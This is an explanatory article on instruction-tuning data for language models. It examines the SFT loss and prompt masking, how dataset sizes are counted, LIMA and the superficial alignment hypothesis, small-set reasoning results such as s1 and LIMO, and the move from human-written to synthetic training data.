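# Data quality and quantity in instruction tuning: how many examples are enough, and whether later training repairs bad ones

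## What is instruction tuning, and what is the usual advice about its data?

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests. Developers start with a base model, which has only been through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then train it further on prompts paired with good answers, usually called completions. This procedure is also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

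In the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert illustrates the difference between a base model and an instruction-tuned one with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a training stage that can follow instruction tuning.) A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The base model may have learned the fact too, but it produces a likely continuation of the prompt, which is not always an answer.

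Before training, software wraps each message in special tokens that mark whether it is the user's or the assistant's turn. All later stages use the same wrapping. A small experiment that accompanies the book trains a base model of one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of human-written examples, and prints sample outputs every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the special tokens. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

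### The loss, and which tokens count

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Write $x_i$ for a prompt, $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$ for the tokens of its completion, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Over $N$ pairs, the conventional loss, as Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, define it, is

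$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

The model assigns each completion token a probability based on the prompt and the completion so far. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero if every token has probability one, and it grows as the probabilities fall.

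Pretraining uses the same loss but counts every token. In SFT, developers usually mask the prompt by giving each of its tokens a weight of zero. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens of a code answer to train on, notes that masked tokens drop out of the loss but stay in the context. The prompt therefore affects every probability in the sum, even though the model isn't trained to produce it.

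Here is the France example, with invented probabilities for a model at the start of tuning.

| Token | Trained on? | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | no | | |
| What is the capital of France? (all tokens) | no | | |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | no | | |
| The | yes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| capital | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| of | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
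| France | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End-of-text marker | yes | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The eight values sum to 5.14, so the loss, their average, is 0.64. About three quarters of it comes from the opening word and the end marker, which start and end the answer. "Paris" contributes little because the model already gave it a high probability.

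Now suppose the completion contained the wrong answer, "Lyon", and the model gave that token a probability of 0.01. The token would contribute 4.61 to the loss, more than any other, so training would push hardest towards making the model produce it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the completion is true. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the completion contains, which is why errors in the data are a concern.

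*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons to mask the prompt. Computing loss on it uses training signal on predicting what users will ask, which the model isn't meant to do, and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

Masking the prompt is a convention, and there is evidence that it isn't always the best choice. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, applied the loss to prompts as well and in the best case more than doubled a model's score on AlpacaEval 1.0, a test of conversational answers. The method helped most when instructions were long and outputs short, or when there were few training examples. They attributed the gain to less overfitting. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of prompt weight and completion weight. The conventional setting never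 had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms.

That average somewhat overstates the alternatives' advantage, since it compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting on the same benchmarks. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, a prompt weight above zero was best in 43 and a weight of zero in the other 32. Only five of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero, so chance alone would have given them about 11 wins. Masking looks like a decent default that some tuning can improve on.

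When a conversation has several turns, developers can train on only the last assistant reply, or on every assistant reply while masking what the user wrote. They can also split a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ separate examples, each ending in a different reply.

### The stages that may follow

SFT is usually the first of several steps, and each later step replaces the fixed completion with some kind of judgement.

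Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a model has judged which is better. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to predict these judgements. The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no reward model or newly sampled answers.

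Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program that checks the model's answer. On a mathematics problem, for example, the model gets a reward only if its answer is right. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published a complete recipe of this kind, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Their eight-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6 on their benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 at the end. Between the end of SFT and the end of training, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 43.7, while its safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5. Advice about SFT data may therefore hold for scores measured at one of these points but not the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later open model family, keeps the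 order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but its developers built the SFT set for its reasoning models from thinking traces, which are long written-out reasoning that leads up to the answer.

### What "a million examples" can mean

Dataset sizes in this field are hard to compare because people count different things.

The number of prompts is one measure of dataset size. Lambert and colleagues list 939,344 prompts for the SFT stage of Tülu 3. This total is not quite the number of different prompts, since it counts 24 hand-prepared ones as 240.

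A sample is a prompt paired with a completion, so one prompt can produce many samples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples with answers from a teacher model, meaning one whose outputs are used to train another model. They found that sampling several answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge a data source by a factor of at least 16. At 16 answers per question, 1.2 million examples would require only 75,000 questions. Such a set would have more samples than Tülu 3 but less than a tenth as many prompts.

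Instruction-tuning datasets also differ in the length of their examples. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert puts the Tülu 3 SFT set at about 300 million tokens and the Olmo 3 reasoning set, from about a year later, at about 20 billion. Lambert attributes this more than sixtyfold increase to reasoning models training on more tokens per prompt. The Tülu 3 figure works out to roughly 320 tokens per example, including the prompt, whereas a single thinking trace can run to many thousands.

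Finally, a model can go through the same data more than once, and each pass is called an epoch. Tülu 3 used two epochs, so its models processed about 600 million tokens in SFT. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 12 epochs on an SFT set of about 25 billion tokens, which comes to 300 billion, or 500 times as much. Both projects could still describe their training as one round of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the second model is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, including the prompt, so its loss covers material that ordinary SFT would skip.

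Length also affects how much each example counts. In a batch with one completion of 10 tokens and another of 990, the short answer carries 1% of the weight if the software averages over all tokens, as in the formula above. It carries half if the software averages within each example first and then across examples. Lambert and colleagues came across this by accident, when models trained with one codebase scored worse than models trained with another. They traced the gap largely to how the software averaged the loss, and settled on summing over tokens, which weights all tokens equally. With that method, a few thousand long reasoning traces can outweigh a much larger number of short chat replies.

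### Lambert's four principles

The RLHF Book chapter condenses the practical advice into four points:

- High-quality data is key. The completions are what the model actually learns from, since in many cases it does not train on predicting the prompts.
- Around one million prompts can produce a model capable of excellent RLHF and other later training. Going further can still help, but the returns diminish quickly.
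- The best prompts are similar in distribution to the tasks the model is meant for.
- If further stages follow, the model can recover from some noise (errors of whatever kind) in the instruction-tuning data. Getting the whole sequence right matters more than fixating on each stage.

This is experienced advice from someone who has trained such models, and it is also several claims of very different standing.

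Once the prompt is masked, the model learns from completions by construction. The claim that good completions matter more than a large number of them is empirical and does not follow from the masking. Prompts still matter, because the choice of prompts determines which completions are in the set. Testing the claim about quality requires holding the prompts fixed and varying the answers, or comparing a small careful set with a large careless one.

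The chapter gives no experiment or citation for the one-million figure. It most likely comes from Tülu 3, on which Lambert was first author. The lecture takes its example budgets from that project: about a million prompts for SFT, about a million for preference tuning and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning. These numbers are loose, since the Tülu 3 paper lists 425,145 prompts for preference tuning and Lambert warns of large variance. Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller portions of their SFT set, and the average score was still rising when they reached the full set. They stopped there because they had allocated other prompts to preference tuning. If the figure does come from Tülu 3, it is the size at which one successful project stopped without having seen the gains level off.

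Lambert is more tentative in the lecture than in the book. In the slides, he says that prompt counts have fallen slightly with reasoning models and calls the matter an "open research problem". He also says that SFT on millions of prompts often still shows strong gains, citing the OpenThoughts data, which is hard to reconcile with quickly diminishing returns. However, a million prompts may be enough for good later training even if adding more would still bring gains, and a tenth as many may be enough too.

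Tülu 3 offers some direct support for the advice to match prompts to tasks. When Lambert and colleagues removed the mathematics data, the score on grade-school word problems fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and the MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5, while most other scores barely moved. This shows that a model does worse at a skill without data aimed at it, but not how closely the data must match the task.

Most of the uncertainty is in the claim about noise, because "some" doesn't specify which kinds. Wrong final answers, faulty steps that lead to right answers, broken formatting and false facts are all noise, and there is no reason to expect later training to affect them in the same way. A program that checks only final answers can't detect a faulty step that leads to a right one, and preference judgements can correct only the errors the judge notices. A rise in scores after SFT, such as Tülu 3's, is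 not evidence that a model has recovered from bad data, because the same later stages might have improved a model trained on cleaner data as much or more. To settle the question, researchers would need to train one model on clean SFT data and another on data with known errors, put both through identical later training, and measure the remaining gap.

Lambert's remark about the whole training sequence is another separate claim. It implies that the SFT data that gives the best score right after SFT won't necessarily give the best final model. This could be true even if no later stage repaired an error.

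## Can a thousand examples be enough?

Lambert's figure of a million prompts is a thousand times the size of the dataset in *LIMA*, the best-known case for small data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts and completions, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The resulting model was competitive with some commercial chatbots of the time, and they concluded that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

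### The LIMA experiment

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of the examples, half of them on science and technology. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted widely varied prompts and completions that all sounded like the same helpful assistant, so they filtered strictly. They took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

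The whole set was about 750,000 tokens, a four-hundredth of the Tülu 3 SFT set. Training ran for 15 epochs, and the team hand-picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They couldn't use the model's predictions on held-out text to decide when to stop, as is usual, because its predictions on held-out Stack Exchange text got worse as training went on while its answers got better.

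In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. For each pair, they chose the better answer or marked that neither was significantly better. The other models included Alpaca 65B, which is the same LLaMA model as LIMA but tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred |
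|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

People usually quote the finding that LIMA's answer was equal or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure combines the 18% in which workers preferred LIMA's answer and the 25% in which they had no clear preference. They preferred GPT-4's answer more than three times as often as LIMA's. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative about data because both models started from the same weights. LIMA, trained on 1,000 carefully prepared examples, won about twice as often as Alpaca, trained on 52,000.

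To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets and had GPT-3.5 grade each model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples per set, training on filtered Stack Exchange answers led to higher grades than training on wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions. The team took this as evidence that diverse prompts help, but conceded that the two sources may differ in other ways. Filtered Stack Exchange answers also led to grades half a point higher than unfiltered ones. Enlarging the filtered set up to 16-fold didn't raise the grades.

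A few examples of a kind missing from the training set could still improve the model a lot. LIMA's original training set had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the team added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Ten chats is a small test, but a drop in failures from 36% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

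### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. "Alignment" here means turning a model into an assistant, not the wider problem of making AI safe. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough, because it takes few to demonstrate a format.

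LIMA is only indirect evidence for this. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token. The tuned model answered a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

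Across 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same top token at 77.7% of positions. The chat model's top token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The differences also shrank as an answer went on.

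If the base model already ranks most tokens this way, a good prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing instructions and three sample answers. OpenAI models graded the results on a five-point scale. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developers' tuned version. For Llama-2-7B, the chat version scored higher, at 4.47 against 4.33 for the prompted base version.

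Agreement on 92% of tokens is weaker evidence than it seems. The base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far, so once that text sets out an approach, the base model only has to continue it. The few tokens that differ may also be the ones that matter most. In the capital-of-France example, the right answer differs from a wrong one in only one token out of eight, and a single wrong digit can make the result of a long calculation wrong. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those using their prompt, were weak at code and mathematics.

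### What the judges rewarded

*MetaAI*, a 2023 forum post, complains that LIMA's team ran no standard benchmarks, so nobody could tell whether the model had more factual knowledge or could write working code. The post also criticizes the ties, estimating that without them LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 45% with Bard. The team tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and found 80% of its responses safe, but they didn't run the same prompts on the other models, so there is nothing to compare that figure with.

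One reader replied that human judgement is generally better than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data. That is a fair defence of the main comparison, but not of the ablations, which used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

The grading scale in those ablations is a problem because a 6 differed from a 5 in organisation, and the description of a 6 mentions headings, bullet points and numbered lists. A model that already organises its answers well can gain little on this scale, however many more examples it trains on. The half-point gain from filtering is also hard to interpret, because the filter selected for style and length as well as quality.

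All the examples in the quantity test also came from Stack Exchange. More answers from the same sites add few new kinds of task, so the plateau doesn't show how more varied data would have affected the results. Zhou and colleagues similarly argued that more examples don't help unless the prompts also become more diverse. Their experiment doesn't establish the popular claim that a thousand examples are enough and more are a waste.

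### Scoring answers by whether they are right

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the quantity test on tasks with objective scores. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on five datasets:

- 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems
- 2,700 questions, many of which need two facts in a row
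- 10,000 coding examples
- two instruction-following sets, of 5,000 and 15,000 examples.

For each dataset they tuned separate copies of a model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as the data went.

Accuracy kept rising with more data. It followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. On such a curve, ten times the data always multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $10^{1/b}$. Suppose $b$ is 10 and a model scores 30% after 100 examples. It would then score about 38% after 1,000 and 48% after 10,000. The gains continue, but each one costs ten times as many examples as the one before. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't pass 100%, and the results for instruction following were less regular than the rest.

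The team then used GPT-4o to sort wrong answers by type of error, for the base model and for models tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors levelled off by about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set. This supports half of the hypothesis, since tuning does teach format very quickly, but it also goes on improving more than format. The team also reports that total mistakes correlate better with reasoning errors than with formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics for Llama-3-8B), but with only four models on each curve, that difference is weak evidence.

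They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 examples from the task itself. They then compared the two models by accuracy and by which one's answers GPT-4o preferred when given LIMA's instructions for judges.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA-tuned | Judge preferred task-tuned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
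| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA-tuned model got 85% of the problems wrong but won 84% of the comparisons. The task data trains a model to write a terse chain of sub-questions, while the LIMA data trains it to write like an assistant. Under LIMA's instructions, judges pick the answer that best satisfies the user's needs, with no mention of correctness. Judges aren't always misled, since preference and accuracy agree in the second row, but a win rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

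The table shows that 1,000 general examples don't substitute for 1,000 relevant ones, which fits Lambert's advice to match prompts to the intended tasks. It doesn't show that 1,000 examples are too few, because both models had 1,000.

### The claim returns for reasoning

In early 2025, two teams reported excellent mathematics results from fine-tuning on about a thousand examples. Until then, small training sets had seemed to work for chat but not for mathematics.

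Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two smaller models could solve. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

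The main test was AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students. The score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with budget forcing, in which software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6%.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples. They began with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They then chose solutions, from people and from models, that spelled out the hard steps and checked intermediate results. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME24 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems. The two teams' starting scores on AIME24 differ by ten points for the same model, which shows how much the results depend on the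 testing procedure. When Ye and colleagues tuned the model on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an early release of the data that Guha and colleagues later expanded, it reached only 50.2% on AIME24.

Both teams suggested a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which pretraining has already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning and a few long demonstrations activate it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still draws that conclusion from the s1 result.

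The headline scores are real, but the teams' own data give less support to "less is more" than their titles suggest. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, the model scored 53.3% on AIME24, against 50.0% for the selected thousand. The difference is one problem, and the confidence interval runs from the full set being 13 points worse to it being 20 points better. The small set roughly matched the large one with under 2% of the training compute, but did not beat it. A random thousand scored 36.7%, four problems fewer than the selected thousand, which is better evidence that selection helped.

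These small sets also come from much larger pools. To find the 817 examples, researchers had to assemble millions of candidates and run strong models over them.

### How much the model already had

Ye and colleagues tested their explanation by tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 94.8%.

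So most of the final score depends on what the model had learned before this training. The team credits pretraining, which is probably the main cause, but the comparison can't isolate it because neither model was strictly a base model. Their developers had already instruction-tuned them, in different ways. s1 and LIMO show that about a thousand examples can turn a capable chat model into a reasoning model, which is a different claim from LIMA's.

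Results on a weaker model support the same conclusion. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 rose from 49.1% to 56.5% after training on the LIMO data and to 59.4% after training on the s1 data. Training on 1,000 random examples from the paper's own collection gave 57.8%, 10,000 random examples gave 61.3%, and larger sets gave further gains. The small sets helped but left the model far below 90%, and careful selection made little visible difference.

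### What the later replies found

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, retested the public models on AIME24, averaging eight attempts at each problem. LIMO scored 53.8%, roughly matching its published score. The original s1 scored 35.8%, about 20 points below its published score, which the team suggests came from a single lucky run. OpenThinker-32B, the public model tuned on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, scored 64.2%, higher than LIMO. Ye and colleagues had reported that the LIMO dataset gave better results than OpenThoughts.

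One of these reruns isolates the effect of completions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes *s1.1* as a second version of s1 that keeps the same questions but replaces the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open reasoning model. In the rerun, s1.1 scored 56.3%, more than 20 points above s1. Changing the teacher made a larger difference than Muennighoff and colleagues had found when they replaced a random thousand examples with a selected thousand. This is good evidence for Lambert's view that completions matter most, at least for reasoning traces.

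Sun and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on increasingly large random samples of R1 traces and split the 30 problems into four levels of difficulty. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Examples | All 30 | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
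| 1,000 | 55.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The model did worse after tuning on 100 examples than with no tuning. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, it learned to solve nearly all the medium problems, and after that almost all the improvement came from the hard ones. Part of this pattern follows from how the team defined "medium", as the problems that models like s1.1 and LIMO mostly solve. That definition doesn't explain the steady improvement on the hard problems.

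Selecting examples helped little here too. The team built a set of about 1,000 examples from the training problems most similar to the hard test problems, which gave it an unfair advantage. It scored five points higher than a random thousand on the hard test problems, while doubling the random set added ten points. Training on a thousand problems from any single branch of mathematics gave overall scores between 51% and 59%.

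Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, tried to reconcile the two camps with a theory. They studied a simple linear classifier whose training labels come from an imperfect source. A separate judge, also imperfect, chooses which examples to keep. In their analysis, keeping only the hard examples gives the lowest error when data is plentiful and the label source is good. When data is scarce or the source is poor, keeping every example is best. They liken the source to the language model, which is strong on the average AIME problem but weak on the hardest ones, so they expect a small selected set to do better on average and a large set to do better on hard problems.

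The idea is plausible, but the evidence for its first half compares scores obtained under different conditions. The model trained on s1's thousand examples scored 56.7% with forced extra reasoning, while the model trained on the full 59,000 scored 53.3% without it. When neither used forced extra reasoning, the thousand-example model scored 50.0%, so there is no paradox to explain. On these problems, more data was about as good or better throughout.

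### What a small set can and cannot teach

Small sets of examples teach the form of an answer very well. Besides their result with the 30 dialogues, Zhou and colleagues found that six examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings, were enough for LIMA to write a well-structured marketing plan, a format absent from its training data. The long, self-checking style of a reasoning model seems to take more examples to teach, roughly 500 to 1,000 traces, but it is still a matter of form. The style carries over from one branch of mathematics to another and lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

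A thousand examples can show a model what a careful solution looks like, but making each step reliable takes more training. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, LIMO solved about 87% of the AIME24 problems at least once in eight attempts, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90%, but its average per attempt was 53.8%, against 78.8% for R1. Small error rates compound over long solutions. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step problem correctly about 60% of the time, and at 99% per step the figure is 90%.

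Learning one new fact doesn't generalise to others the way learning a format does. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned the base Llama-3-8B model on direct questions about 100 news events from after its training data ended, one question per event. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, which need the new fact and one further step, rose from 12% to 37%. A copy first trained on multi-step reasoning rose from 27% to 55%, a similar gain. When the team put the fact in the prompt instead, the base model reached 34% and the reasoning-trained copy 71%. So tuning can add knowledge, contrary to the strict form of the hypothesis, but only one fact at a time, and the answers still contain many invented details.

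Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

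This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The length includes the compressed training data if the program tunes the model, or the prompt if it prompts the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that are otherwise complex, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small image, were enough for strong results on some of their tasks.

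Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, took the hypothesis to imply that performance should stop improving after a few examples. The definition avoids this objection partly by weakening the hypothesis, which no longer claims that a small set is enough to reach the best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a threshold for what counts as short.

Their measurements at different stages of training are the most relevant to whether a thousand examples can be enough. For a model that had only been pretrained, scores typically levelled off only when programs reached megabytes or gigabytes. After full post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. LIMA's 750,000 tokens are roughly three megabytes of uncompressed text, at the bottom of the range for the pretrained model.

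## Why did datasets grow from thousands of human answers to millions of synthetic ones?

LIMA's dataset was small even for 2023, but not by a huge margin. Companies that paid people to write answers were collecting ten to thirty thousand of them. By 2026, one public recipe had more than 26 million examples, and models had written nearly all of the answers.

### When people wrote the answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT was one of the models that set the pattern of SFT followed by RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its SFT data, which consisted of about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Some prompts came from customers, but the contractors had to invent others because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, which was a base model. Training ran for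 16 epochs. As with LIMA, the model's predictions on held-out text got worse after the first epoch, while people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

Much larger sets already existed. For comparison, OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Meta had access to such sets too, but according to *Llama 2* (2023), it found that many third-party examples lacked diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of them, trained on several thousand better ones from paid annotators, and got notably better results.

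Meta stopped at 27,540 examples because tens of thousands seemed to be enough for a good result, and because the team compared 180 handwritten answers with answers from the tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. It therefore moved its annotators from writing answers to judging them, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. The check is weak evidence, since it covered only 180 examples and the developers did it themselves. It suggests that more answers written by these annotators would have improved this model little, but it doesn't show that more SFT data would have been useless.

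The team's explanation was that a model trained on demonstrations learns the full range of the annotators' writing, including the careless part, and can't get better than the best annotators. Judging is easier than writing, so people can still give useful feedback on answers they couldn't have written.

Little of this paid data became public. In 2024, Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he knew of only one open dataset of this kind, No Robots, which has about 10,000 human-written examples. He recalled repeating a rule of thumb of 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preference judgements, and said that collecting data in that style and at that scale now felt antiquated.

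### Early synthetic data and the imitation objection

A cheaper method had appeared by the end of 2022. Self-Instruct gave a language model a few example tasks and had it write about 52,000 new instructions with answers. Alpaca, from 2023, used the same idea with a stronger OpenAI model and also had 52,000 examples. Other groups collected, for free, ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Several of these projects reported that their models came close to ChatGPT.

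Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether that was true. They tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the tuned models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't improve the benchmark results, but using a larger base model did.

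Their measurements of style explain the gap. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the model tuned on the most data 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% between the same two models. The tuned models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, and raters without expert knowledge couldn't easily tell the difference.

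The study had a different outcome with a second, narrow dataset, for which the team wrote 6,000 short factual questions and answers modelled on the Natural Questions benchmark. The table gives scores on that benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | No tuning | Tuned on broad conversations | Tuned on 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

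Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one skill is feasible, but imitating a whole model would take an enormous and far more varied dataset. They reasoned that ChatGPT had learned its abilities from pretraining on perhaps a thousand times more text. They also warned that training a model to output facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess.

The table probably overstates both effects, because the benchmark marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the reference. This penalizes models that learned from ChatGPT to reply in full paragraphs, even when those paragraphs contain the right answer, and favors models that learned to reply in a few words. The lack of improvement on the other benchmarks is better evidence for the objection.

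### How developers make a synthetic dataset

The early sets contained whatever the teacher happened to write. Developers now put much more work into choosing the prompts and checking the answers.

Synthetic datasets start with prompts, which can come from logs of real conversations, from collections of problems such as programming contests, or from a model. For their narrow dataset, Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from the validation set of Natural Questions, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them at random, and asked for similar ones. Prompts can also come from finished human work. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, starts from commits, which are recorded changes to a software project. According to the Poolside Team's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), each commit supplies a description of the problem, the code to work on, and a set of hidden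 tests. The programmer's original change is the reference solution. Poolside keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them. With further filters for popularity and code quality, about 236,000 commits yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks.

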